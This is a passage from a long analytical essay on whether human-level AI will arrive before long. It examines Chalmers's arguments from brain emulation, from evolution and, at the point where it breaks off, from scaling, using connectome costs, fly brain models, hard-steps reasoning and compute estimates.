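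Loss of interest is harder to judge than its row suggests, because people sometimes lose interest for good reason. Suppose funders give up in 2150 after a century of expensive failure. The truth of the premise would still depend on whether another 150 years of work would have succeeded, and we couldn't find out by waiting, because nobody would be doing that work. A war or any other defeater would create the same difficulty.

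The entry on the non-physical mind follows from judging intelligence by behaviour. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that consciousness is something over and above the physical. He accepts that human-level AI may be impossible if non-physical processes help to drive our behaviour and nobody can copy or create them, though he sees little evidence for this. A physical limit on digital computers would matter only if no other kind of machine could get round it, because his argument doesn't require the machine to be an ordinary digital computer.

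These last two verdicts don't depend on the time frame, because a non-physical mind or a law of physics that prevents human-level AI now would still prevent it in 2900. The other six can change with the deadline. If the deadline is 2040, a ten-year chip shortage could be a defeater, and so could a war from which research recovered by 2080. If the right algorithm isn't discovered until 2060, its absence is a delay for Chalmers's claim but a missing capacity for the claim that there will be human-level AI by 2040. A sceptic who says that AI won't arrive by 2040 because nobody has the right algorithm may therefore be correct without giving any reason to reject the equivalence premise.

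## Test the argument from brain emulation

Chalmers relied mainly on brain emulation to show that people could build human-level AI if they tried. Chalmers set out the argument in three steps and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

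Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, so it would be surprising if the brain were not. He gives two reasons for the second step. Computers can simulate physical processes as closely as we like, so in principle they can simulate any machine. Scientists also keep getting better at understanding and modelling living machines, with no limit in sight. The third step is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers calls a model an emulation only if it copies the brain's internal processes in enough detail to behave roughly as the brain does, and he judges intelligence by behaviour.

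J. R. Lucas, Hubert Dreyfus, Roger Penrose and some dualists reject one of the first two steps on principle. For anyone who thinks the brain is an ordinary physical mechanism, the main worry is the second step, particularly the words "before long". The point about physics gives little support for those words, because a brain contains something like 10^26 atoms and no foreseeable computer could keep track of them all. The argument therefore needs a much cruder model, of whole neurons or parts of neurons, to be good enough.

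### Copying without understanding

The argument from brain emulation is attractive because it needs no theory of intelligence. Engineers might copy a brain without knowing how it thinks, just as someone who knows no Greek can copy out a Greek manuscript.

Nobody yet knows which biological details of the brain a faithful emulation must copy and which it can leave out. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls this a central, unresolved question. The candidates include direct electrical contacts between neurons, the brain's many cells that are not neurons, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond. Emulation therefore requires a good theory of neurons instead of a theory of intelligence. This is an advantage, because researchers can test a theory of neurons on a worm or a fly.

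In the 2012 symposium, Plotnitsky objected that the brain might be too complex to copy. According to Awret, Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate the smallest physical processes arbitrarily closely. Chalmers replied that he had assumed a timescale of centuries and saw little reason to think the brain's intelligent processes were too complex to emulate in that time. He added that Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested it might take only decades, though he was slightly skeptical of this.

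This reply is reasonable, but it is mostly a judgment about how much people can achieve in three hundred years. A better answer to the point about arbitrarily close simulation is that the argument doesn't need the simulation to be that close. No weather model can predict whether it will rain in Leeds on a given day three months from now, because small errors grow, but a good model still produces realistic weather. Likewise, an emulation could drift from what the original person would have said next and still be just as intelligent.

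### From a living brain to a model

Researchers first record the neurons of a living animal with fine electrodes, or alter the neurons genetically so that they glow when active and film them through a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light, a technique called optogenetics, to see which others respond.

Next, researchers map the connectome, which destroys the brain. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Finally, modellers write equations for the neurons and adjust the unknown quantities until the model reproduces the recordings. They can then test the model against recordings they held back, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

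Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation, which matches a system's outputs without copying what causes them. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none.

On their definition, a poor model can still be an emulation, because they treat faithfulness as a separate matter of degree. Chalmers's definition requires a model to succeed before it counts as an emulation. An announcement that a brain has been emulated may therefore be true on their definition without supporting the third step of his argument.

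### Recording falls far short

Zanichelli and colleagues measured progress since 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. Electrodes could record a few hundred neurons at once in 2008 and can now record several thousand. Calcium imaging, which makes neurons glow, has gone from recording a few thousand neurons to about a million in a mouse's cortex, and to nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish. Counting both the number of neurons and the sampling rate, recordings now contain about a hundred times more data than in 2008. But nobody has recorded every spike (the brief electrical pulse a neuron fires) from 90% of the neurons in any animal.

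Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, assumes that researchers would need to sample all 86 billion neurons in a human brain 200 times a second, or 17.2 trillion measurements a second. The best optical methods sample a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements, which is 860,000 times too few. If recording kept improving a hundredfold every 17 years, closing that gap would take about 50 years. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives a slower long-run rate of about fivefold per decade, which would take about 85 years.

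Both figures are probably too optimistic for human brains, since optical methods cover an area only a few millimetres wide and require surgery to reach the tissue. Schons expects whole-brain recording to remain infeasible in the near term for any brain larger than a cubic millimetre. Without such recordings, modellers would have to infer neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules, an approach Schons calls speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

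This is why *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms, as the main barrier. The most useful data, recordings of neural activity and a wiring map from the same animal, are also the rarest. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then scanned its brain. This took hundreds of attempts, and the project has cost more than $10 million since 2019.

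### The price of a wiring diagram

Mapping has advanced faster. The first complete connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 and cost about $16,500 per neuron, or about $5 million for all 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost in recent larval zebrafish projects at roughly $100 per neuron. The table multiplies several per-neuron prices by the number of neurons in three brains.

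| Price per neuron | Fruit fly (140,000 neurons) | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | $2.3 billion | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | $140 million | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $14 million | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $140,000 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | $1,400 | $700,000 | $860 million |

A human connectome would be out of reach for any government at $100 per neuron, and a very expensive international project at $1. But $100 is the price for small neurons. Schons reports that proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has more branches, can take 40 hours or more. Schons puts proofreading alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. A 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for proofreading a whole mouse brain is lower, at $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.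 At either price, proofreading a human brain would cost trillions of dollars.

The largest complete brain map so far is the connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which an international team published in September 2026. It contains 166,700 neurons. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human work, even with AI doing much of the tracing. That is about half an hour per neuron. At the same rate, a human brain would take nearly 23 million years of work.

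Only automation could bring the cost down far enough. According to Schons, Google's tracing software PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. If that held for mice, proofreading would fall from $1,000 to about $12.50 per neuron. Schons thinks the total cost per neuron would have to be $10 for a billion-dollar mouse connectome and one cent for a billion-dollar human one. Other groups are swelling brain tissue with a polymer so that ordinary light microscopes can resolve it, and labelling each neuron with its own combination of proteins so that software can distinguish it from its neighbours.

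*State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects that mapping a brain's connections will cost about $1 per neuron by 2030. Between 1986 and the mid-2020s the cost halved about every five years, and at that pace it would reach $1 around 2060, so the 2030 projection depends on a sharp break with the trend. Even at $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion, and it would not include the recordings or the model.

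### Computers are nearly big enough

A gaming computer can run a simple model of every neuron in a fly's brain. Schons estimates that a mouse model with the simplest kind of neuron would need about 20 GPUs, the chips companies also use to train AI, and a human one about 20,000. The human model would need one to three petabytes of memory and about 10^19 FLOP/s. Models with more detailed neurons would need more of both. But companies already train language models on clusters of 20,000 GPUs or more, so computing power is no longer an obvious obstacle.

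Moving data is the harder problem. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, and their model ran at 1/120 of natural speed. The chips spent much of the time waiting for messages from one another. Zanichelli and colleagues name memory and the connections between chips as the main hardware limits on emulating mammal brains.

The Fudan model resembled a human brain only in size. The team estimated its wiring from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. They gave each neuron about 600 synapses (connections to other neurons), a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

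### How far wiring alone goes

The best evidence that a wiring diagram captures much of what a brain does comes from the fruit fly. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from a female fly's connectome and gave every one the same properties. Each neuron's voltage v follows this equation:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

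Here V_rest is the resting voltage of −52 millivolts, g is the input from other neurons and T is 20 milliseconds. With no input, the voltage drifts back to rest. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and then resets. Each time an excitatory neuron fires, g in every downstream neuron rises by 0.275 millivolts per synapse. If the firing neuron is inhibitory, g falls by the same amount. Either change fades within milliseconds. A single spike arriving through 40 excitatory synapses adds 11 millivolts to g, which fades too fast to make the receiving neuron fire, though a rapid burst of such spikes can.

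The 0.275 was the only number the researchers fitted. They chose it so that strong activity in the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would drive MN9, a neuron that helps extend the mouthparts, to about 80% of its maximum rate. Everything else came from the connectome, from predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, or from earlier studies.

The result depended on the wiring. Activating the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real connection strengths, but in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled. The researchers also used optogenetics to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the mouthparts extend, and 10 of them did. It had predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of those also made the mouthparts extend. Its accuracy was about 95%, although predicting "no effect" every time would have scored 87%.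 Of all 164 predictions the researchers could test, 91% were right, or 84% excluding the optogenetic screen.

This is a remarkable result for a model with one adjustable number, but the model leaves out some features of a real brain. Its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing, whereas inhibiting a neuron in a real fly can stop its ongoing activity and release other neurons from its control. The model also missed the role of a neuron type called Usnea, which appears to work partly through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model doesn't include.

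Training can make up for some of the missing measurements. Another group built a model of the fly's visual system from its wiring and trained it on a visual task, without fitting it to recordings of neurons. According to The Transmitter, the model's predictions agreed almost entirely with data from 26 studies of living flies. If this worked for other parts of the brain, modellers would need far fewer recordings.

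### Flies that walk and play video games

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). A video showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom dust off its antennae, then walking on and eating.

Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team, which includes Philip Shiu, joined the 2024 brain model to existing models of fly vision and of a fly's body. Virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and a few of its output neurons set the virtual fly's speed and direction or make it groom or eat. By comparison, a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body. The team chose by hand how strongly each output affects movement,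 and separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs. Eon Systems calls the visual input somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the virtual fly does.

The brain model therefore selects among a few actions, while the controllers produce the lifelike walking. Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, showed how misleading lifelike movement can be. Her team took a fixed network based on the worm's connectome and trained other networks to link it to a simulated fly body. This "digital sphinx" learned to walk like a fly, even though worms have no legs. "We need to be really careful in interpreting this kind of work," Brunton told The Transmitter. A convincing walk is no evidence that Eon's brain model is right, though the sphinx doesn't rule that out.

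A real brain's wiring may still be a useful starting point for training. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fly's connectome as the structure of a controller for a simulated fly and trained it by reinforcement learning. The controller learned from less practice than the other networks they tried. But once a network has been trained to perform a task, its success isn't evidence of how a fly's brain does the task.

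Within days of the male fly connectome's release, hobbyists were connecting it to video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64. Gizmodo (2026) describes a video of the Super Mario 64 version, in which Mario jumps about and repeatedly bumps into walls.

In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that most of these projects whose source code was available had no complete loop from the senses through the brain to movement. The creator of a fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber said it was overtrained on one song and could not play others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other hobbyists added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, or trained the connections themselves, which in Mineault's view makes the connectome "beside the point".

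Mineault still thinks the male connectome could greatly improve simulation, because it includes the nerve cord that links the brain to the body. Modellers could use real wiring where Eon used hand-set links. But a connectome gives only the number of synapses between two neurons, not how strong each synapse is, how long its signal takes or the neurons' electrical properties.

### The worm, forty years on

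Work on the worm C. elegans suggests that a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Researchers have had the worm's connectome since 1986, and any modern computer has enough power to simulate its 302 neurons. Their models now reproduce specific behaviours, but nobody has an emulation that does everything the worm does.

One practical reason is that a crawling worm swings its head and twists into shapes that no current software can follow. As a result, the best recordings capture less than a third of its neurons while it moves freely, compared with about half when researchers hold it still. Schons uses this to argue that the smallest animal isn't always the easiest to emulate.

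That is a fair defence, but Shiu and colleagues cite evidence that the worm's wiring is a poor guide to how activity spreads through its nervous system, because many signals travel outside the synapses. Even a perfectly accurate map of the synapses would miss those signals.

Most brain models also can't learn. Animals store much of what they learn by changing the strength of their synapses, but in the fly model those strengths are fixed. When activity dies down, every neuron returns to its resting voltage and the model is back in its original state, so it would react to the thousandth drop of sugar as it did to the first. Each simulated trial lasted one second, so the inability to learn hardly affected the results.

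A human brain emulation with fixed synapses might hold a conversation for a minute or two, but it would form no lasting memories, so it would fall short of human level for the same reason GPT-5 does.

To fix this, modellers would need to know the rules by which synapses change over hours and days. These rules are hard to measure because electron microscopy, which shows each synapse in detail, works only on dead brains, so it can't show the same synapse before and after learning. Eon Systems admits that learning, hunger, hormones and other internal states are largely missing from its simulated fly. Chalmers did include changing synapses among the things he expected people to simulate well by 2100.

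### Centuries or decades

Schons, who once found brain emulation absurd, now expects accurate models of brains with fewer than a million neurons in three to eight years. Schons then expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But Schons calls these estimates optimistic and allows another 20 to 50 years for the human brain, which could delay it to the end of the century. Schons also doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, because much of the work is handling tissue and the chemical steps can't be rushed.

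Even the optimistic dates are very uncertain. The mouse models built so far cover only parts of the brain, such as a column of 50,000 neurons in the visual cortex. A US government project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The forecast for human brains depends on emulations of smaller brains succeeding, and nobody has finished one yet.

A time frame of centuries makes many of these difficulties less serious. If mapping a human neuron properly took a thousand times more work than anyone expects, and costs kept halving every five years, the delay would be about 50 years. Several such delays would fit before 2300. Plotnitsky's objection has little force for problems of this sort, where people know how to do something but need to do it more cheaply.

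It is stronger where no method exists. Nobody can measure how the synapses of a living human brain change over a week, so there is no price trend for doing it. If an emulation needed that information and there was no way to get or infer it, this would be a missing capacity. But nobody has shown that both conditions hold, and the attempt has barely begun. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. A few decades of slow progress by such a small field are weak evidence of what a large one could do in 270 years.

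I think the second step is therefore more likely than not to be true if "before long" means by 2300.

The evidence for a brain emulation by 2040 is much weaker, so anyone who expects human-level AI that early has to rely on another route.

### Would a generic brain be enough?

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. The equivalence premise doesn't require a copy of a particular person, so a model that behaved like an average person would be enough.

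It is less clear that a model built from many people would behave like a person. Mineault notes that fly brains are very alike and that their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. Combining the brain maps of several flies may therefore produce a model that behaves like a fly. But two people who speak French have probably stored it in different connections, so a model that averaged their brains might not speak any language.

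Small differences in wiring can affect behavior, even in flies. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male fly's brain are specific to males or differ between the sexes, and 12% show differences in wiring, yet males and females respond very differently to the same stimuli.

One way around the problem would be to take the wiring from a single person and use pooled data only for general facts, such as how each type of neuron responds. Another would be to emulate an infant's brain and let it learn. This would avoid copying an adult's knowledge, but it would need accurate rules for how synapses change, as well as a body and other people to learn from. Chalmers allows for simulating the surroundings too, which would take more computing power. Growing up would take the emulated infant about 18 years at natural speed, and 2,160 years at the speed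 of the Fudan simulation.

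## Test the argument from evolution

Brain emulation could fail because nobody can measure enough of a living brain. The argument from evolution avoids this difficulty, because natural selection produced human brains without measuring or copying anything. It also had no foresight. Variants that left more offspring became more common, and over several hundred million years this process led to human intelligence. People can plan, so they might reach the same result much faster.

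Chalmers put the argument like this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He saw several ways to resist it. Evolution might have needed help from a superintelligent being or some other non-mechanical process, a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. He therefore added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. The second premise becomes easier to accept, because it no longer implies that engineers could reproduce a miracle. Anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck now has to reject the first premise instead. The change makes the argument clearer, but it doesn't rule out that evolution needed extraordinary luck.

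The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before people managed it. The two cases differ because people would have been here to notice if no animals could fly, whereas nobody would be around to notice if intelligence had never evolved on a planet.

### Luck that nobody could notice

Of the criticisms in the 2012 symposium, this one moved Chalmers most, and Shulman and Bostrom (2012) worked it out in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. If intelligence evolves on one in ten planets with life, Earth is fairly ordinary, and evolution's success suggests that the problem is not terribly hard. If it evolves on only one in 10^1000, Earth is a rare exception, and engineers who tried to repeat what evolution did would almost certainly fail. In both cases, evolved observers would see that evolution had succeeded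 on their own planet. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and then learn you are in one of the first ten rooms.

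Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in some suitable group, such as everyone God created. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If you then learn that your number is low, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone in the heads world has a low number but only 1% of people in the tails world do.

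Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more people like you exist. Tails therefore starts out 100 times as likely as heads. Learning your room number favours heads by the same factor, so you end up at even odds.

Both assumptions can be applied to the planets, starting with even odds between intelligence evolving on one in ten planets and on one in 10^1000. Under self-sampling, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so our existence leaves the odds even. This assumes a universe big enough to contain somebody even if the one in 10^1000 hypothesis is true. An infinite universe would be big enough. A universe with only 10^24 planets would almost certainly contain nobody under that hypothesis, so our existence would be strong evidence against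 that combination of universe and hypothesis.

Under self-indication, the easier hypothesis becomes far more probable than the harder one, because it implies observers on 10^999 times as many planets. Even if biologists found evidence favouring the harder hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still favour the easier one by 10^975 to one.

The self-indication assumption would therefore be almost enough to save the argument from evolution, and in his reply to the symposium Chalmers said he was fairly sympathetic to the assumption. But it answers a question about biology using hardly any biological evidence. It also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, Shulman and Bostrom point out that if you give any positive probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, self-indication makes you certain of it. I wouldn't rest the case for human-level AI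 on this assumption. Without it, we need evidence that the selection effect can't have produced.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Some of that evidence comes from convergent evolution, where separate lineages develop the same ability independently. Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that anything similar evolved in octopuses. If octopuses are clever, that is evidence that some of the steps toward intelligence are easy, even under self-sampling.

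The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless use tools, solve problems and remember. Their relatives the cuttlefish can remember where and under what conditions they learned something, according to *Time in mind* (2026). Their brains have no hippocampus, which mammals rely on for such memories. Crows and people last shared an ancestor more than 300 million years ago, and an untrained crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools and seem to recognise themselves in mirrors.

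Large brains aren't necessary either. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, perform about as well as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh around 400 grams. The forebrains of birds and mammals are built quite differently, so more than one design seems to work.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that evolution probably did not need extraordinary luck to get from a simple nervous system to a crow's or an elephant's. But they cautioned that an octopus may solve problems by methods that could never be built up into human intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any person at chess and be useless for everything else. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) also warns against treating other animals' minds as lesser versions of our own.

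The lucky break might also have come before the lineages split. Eyes evolved in many lineages, for instance, but they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The evolution of neurons could have been a similar lucky break. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that nervous systems evolved only once, but biologists now debate this. Comb jellies, which look like jellyfish, split off from other animals very early, and *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (2023) says that their nervous system may have a separate origin.

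The most serious gap in this evidence is that none of these animals has human-level intelligence. The first species to reach that level may take over the niche and drive its rivals to extinction, so it would be alone even if the last step were easy. That could explain why there is no second case, but it isn't evidence that the last step was easy. The animal evidence stops short of language and mathematics, where machines have since done best. GPT-5's full marks for reading, writing and mathematics are therefore better evidence about those abilities than octopus behaviour is.

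### What the timing can show

The other evidence is how long evolution took. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years, so people appeared about four-fifths of the way through the time available. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that this lateness suggests intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it typically needed much less, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. So it probably needs much more, and most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

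Carter's model has a number of "hard steps", necessary developments that would each usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the average timing on the rare planets where all the steps happen. With n hard steps and a habitable lifetime t_h, step number m occurs on average at

m × t_h / (n + 1)

The steps are therefore evenly spaced. If people are the last step and arrived at 0.8 of t_h, then n/(n + 1) = 0.8 and n is 4. Watson adds that some steps needed a long time to take effect. For example, bacteria began producing oxygen hundreds of millions of years before it built up in the atmosphere. With 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best estimate falls to between two and three steps, including the arrival of people.

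This is good evidence against a long series of lucky breaks. In the model without delays, the chance that a successful planet finishes n steps in the first 80% of its time is 0.8^n. That is 41% for four steps, but about one in five billion for a hundred.

We can infer very little from Earth's timetable about how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. In the successful attempts, a lock that normally takes a million years will have taken a fraction of an hour, about as long as one that normally takes ten hours. A single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would therefore be consistent with Earth's timetable.

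Which steps were hard matters more for AI. Watson's best candidates in the distant past are oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the origin of complex cells. Engineers need neither, because computers run on electricity. But Watson also counts the abilities that separate people from other animals, arguing that a technological species could have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years, yet none did before humans. If this is right, engineers do have to reproduce an unlikely step somehow.

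Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. In their account, humans evolved late because the environment took billions of years to become suitable. They add that a development can look unique because other examples of it died out or because the first one kept competitors from emerging. They also found it hard to name any single human ability, from tool use to passing on learned behaviour, that has no counterpart in other species. They offer their account as a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have refuted it.

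Watson suggests looking for oxygen in the atmospheres of distant planets. Finding it would count against the hard-steps model. This would be a good test of whether photosynthesis is hard to evolve, but it wouldn't show how hard it is to get from a crow's intelligence to a human's.

### The cost of doing it again

So far evolution has served only as evidence that the problem isn't too hard. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this version of the argument needs a separate reason to think engineers can match what evolution did, and nobody can yet build a machine that feeds and reproduces itself as a housefly does. Another version proposes rerunning evolution on a computer, which would require an enormous amount of computing.

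Shulman and Bostrom estimated the amount by counting neurons. They took 10^19 insects, gave each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which makes 10^25 neurons alive at once. They calculated that simulating a billion years of this in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The range is wide because models of a neuron differ so much in detail. Over the whole year, the total is between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The low end looks like a mistake, because their cheapest model needs about one FLOP/s per neuron, which gives 10^34 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total.

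Cotra (2020) reached a similar figure in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report on how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the economy. Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any time, so together they performed 10^25 FLOP every second. Over the roughly 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10^41 FLOP. This "evolution anchor" is the largest of Cotra's estimates and gets only 10% of the weight in the final forecast.

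Suppose a company manages a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and the largest runs then grow fourfold every year. Reaching 10^41 FLOP would take a little over 19 years, because the required growth factor is 5 × 10^11, or about 4^19.4.

We can't assume that growth like this will continue, because much of it would have to come from higher spending. Shulman and Bostrom reported that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, better hardware would supply a factor of about 800 in 19 years, and spending would have to rise about 600-million-fold. Even if the first run cost only $1 billion, the last would cost thousands of times the world's annual income. With hardware progress alone, the wait would be about 78 years, which would still end well before 2300, but chips would have to keep improving at the old rate throughout.

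Engineers could probably produce intelligence with much less computation than evolution used. Much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Populations also grew as large as their food supply allowed, and simulating them at that size would waste computation. Cotra notes that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, used less computation in training than evolution performed in a second. Shulman and Bostrom thought the savings might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and knew of no good way to tell which. A saving of 10 orders would reduce 10^41 to 10^31, but a saving of 5 would leave 10^36, which is far out of reach for now.

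The 10^41 figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, as Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. By Sempere's figures, Minecraft needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a supercomputer built to model the atmosphere alone runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. One reply on the Effective Altruism Forum was that the animals might only need to play fairly simple games for an enormously long time.

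The total computation depends heavily on whether the creatures can share a world. Simulating their neurons takes 10^25 FLOP/s, so a single shared world could use more than 100 million of those supercomputers before it doubled that figure. If each of the 10^21 creatures needed its own copy of Minecraft, the total would rise to about 5 × 10^48 FLOP. I see little reason why they would need separate copies, since real animals share a planet, so I think Sempere's objection is less damaging than it first appears.

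The estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for one run of evolution on one planet, but intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. If it evolves on one planet in ten, engineers should expect to need about ten runs, or 10^42 FLOP. If it evolves on one in a million, they should expect to need 10^47 FLOP, and at one in 10^1000 the method is infeasible. The selection effect could therefore undermine this version of the argument too.

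### Why Chalmers put it second

In his reply to the symposium, Chalmers pointed out that it would be enough to reproduce a process that resembled the history of life in the relevant ways and ended in an intelligent system, even if it took a quite different path. He had no conclusive argument that this was feasible within centuries, but said he would be surprised if it weren't. He also agreed that the selection effect doesn't undercut the evidence from octopuses.

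He still ranked the argument behind emulation because of the doubts about complexity and luck, and that order seems right. Hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than a single brain, and a brain that already exists can be copied no matter how much luck evolution needed to produce it.

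## Test the argument from scaling

Copying a brain and rerunning evolution are both far from producing a machine that can do an adult's desk work. Machine learning is much closer, and the main reason for expecting it to succeed is a set of trends. Developers have trained language models with more and more computation, and the models have become more and more capable. Anyone who extends those lines far enough reaches human level. In steps, the argument is:

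1. When developers use more computation in training, a model's prediction error falls in a regular way.
2. As the error falls, models can do more kinds of mental work.
3. The computation available for training will keep growing.
4. So, absent defeaters, machine learning will produce human-level AI before long.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow. Ability could rise every year and still level off below human level, just as a child can grow every year and never reach two metres. So the argument needs evidence about how far ability will rise, as well as evidence that it is rising.

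### A law about prediction

A model's prediction error, or loss, is the pre-training penalty averaged over all the tokens in a test text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the model assigns the right token a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it assigns one quarter.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the computation. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

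L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The team's estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, or roughly 6 × N × D FLOP in total.

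The first row of the table describes Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann's team trained. In each later row, the model and the training text are both ten times larger than in the row before.

| Weights | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Loss | Loss above the floor E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

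Each hundredfold increase in computation halves the remaining avoidable error. The exact numbers are uncertain. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to the same data and estimated the floor at about 1.82, which is higher than the loss in the table's second row. But by their estimates, a hundredfold increase still removes a little more than half of the avoidable error.

The computation available is still growing quickly. The *AI scaling* page from the research group Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes about five years. Whether chips, power and money will allow this growth to continue is a separate question, but the third step holds for now.

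### From prediction to ability

The formula has no term for ability. In the table, the typical probability a model gives to the right token rises from 14% to 16% to 17%, but those figures don't show what the models can do.

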